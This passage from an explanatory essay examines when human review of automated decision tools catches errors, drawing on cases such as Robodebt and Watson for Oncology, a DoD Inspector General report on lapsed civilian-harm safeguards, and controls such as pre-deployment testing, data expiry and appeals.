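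According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would notice, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Staff formally had to review the debt notices, but many sent them out without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. The EDPS warns against scapegoating such people and recommends asking why the system left them so many errors to catch.

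Well-designed review does catch errors. Allegheny County's call workers identified many of the families whose risk the tool had understated, and Myanmar specialists found the propaganda in GANNET's output. Buçinca and colleagues showed that changing the design of the review can reduce overreliance even when the tool stays the same.

In both successes, people had information that the tool's output lacked. The call workers could open the original records, and the Myanmar team knew the country. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could also reject recommendations, but they did not favour the fair ones. The evidence therefore supports Green's objection to a rule that merely requires a person to approve each decision, but it supports the reply to Green when that person has independent information and is free to use it.

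Green's argument about blame is harder to answer. According to the error-catching formula, even a perfectly diligent reviewer misses the errors she has no independent information about, and her employer decided how much information she would get. An oversight rule could answer much of this objection by requiring the employer to measure the catch rate before relying on it. Under one proposal in the EDPS paper, by the legal scholar Johann Laux, organisations would justify a system's use in detail and publish tests of how well their human oversight performs.

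### How safeguards lapsed at the Pentagon

Even a sound review process needs staff and money every year. In August 2022 the US Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, examined the plan's status in May.

The department made progress at first. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, revived a school for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions, and began building a database of civilian-harm incidents. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. Even then, offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024. To track progress, the committee relied on an online tool in which offices reported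 on themselves, and one official called the data incomplete and inaccurate.

In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or heavily cutting the centre. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices acted as though he had. The committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors, and specialists left or moved to other work. One command official did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly. By the deadline, the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

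The department disputes parts of this account. The Joint Staff said one objective was complete by December 2024 and offices were still meeting their legal duties, but the DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence. The policy chief rejected the recommendation to plan how to comply with the law, saying reviews were under way. At a hearing described in Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the Army secretary suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption. In its *Annual Report on Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the department says it maintained its policies and guidance that year, which may be true because policies can stay in force after the people who carry them out have gone.

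Critics think the watchdog was too mild. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who believe the measures would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, an informed opinion that nobody has tested. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed more than 150 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026), but one year's total isn't enough to show what the cuts changed.

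The full plan also might not have saved the school in Minab. The database would have recorded harm after strikes, not corrected old target labels. Red teams are more relevant because they were meant to help prevent targets from being misidentified. But someone would still have had to assign one to that site, just as someone would have had to order the optional vetting.

Losing the database does longer-term harm. On the day of the report, according to The Intercept, the commander of the war in Iran said the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may sort incident reports faster, but it can't make up for the lack of records.

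### Controls that don't depend on a reviewer's attention

Some controls work even when the reviewer is tired, hurried or new. They still need maintenance, but they don't require someone to notice each error as it occurs.

**Testing before use.** An office can set a pass mark, then compare a tool's output with ground truth in the place where it will use the tool. A small test can rule out only high error rates. If 60 randomly chosen households all have correct scores, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 households with no errors. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect such tests when they expect human reviewers to catch the problems.

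**Expiry dates on data.** An expiry date blocks an old record until somebody checks it again, whereas an officer can ignore a warning that the record is old. With a one-year limit, a database of 3,000 buildings would need about 12 checks per working day, or three hours of work at 15 minutes each. Each check must use new evidence, because renewing the old label resets the expiry date without showing whether the record is still correct. Aid registers need a different rule. If the software removes a family from the list when their record expires, they stop receiving food, so expiry there should trigger a visit while deliveries continue.

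Linking databases could allow any new note about a building, such as the analyst's 2019 note on the Minab site, to suspend the building's target record until someone resolves the discrepancy. Linking records about people carries more risk, as Mizanur found when Bangladesh's passport system matched him to the refugee register. It can also spread a mistake to every connected system. An agency can reduce both dangers by linking facts about places and keeping personal records separate.

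**Appeals by affected people.** A wrongly excluded family has information the tool lacks. To use it, an agency must tell people that it made a decision and why, in enough detail for them to challenge it. The agency should not treat the number of appeals as an error count. If a tool wrongly excludes 100 families in each of two districts, 40 may appeal where phones work and two where they don't, and the second district will look almost free of errors. Letting people appeal in person would narrow that gap. Nobody can appeal before a missile strike, though US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report civilian casualties afterward.

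**Refusal to deploy.** If a tool fails its test, or the office cannot test it, the office can decline to use it. That makes sense only if the alternative is better, and sometimes it isn't, as the comparison with answering the loudest callers showed. Refusal can also be partial. The office could decide in advance that the tool will make no recommendation for any district where fewer than half the villages have reported. After the flood, it would then send surveyors to District B and keep using the tool where phones still work.
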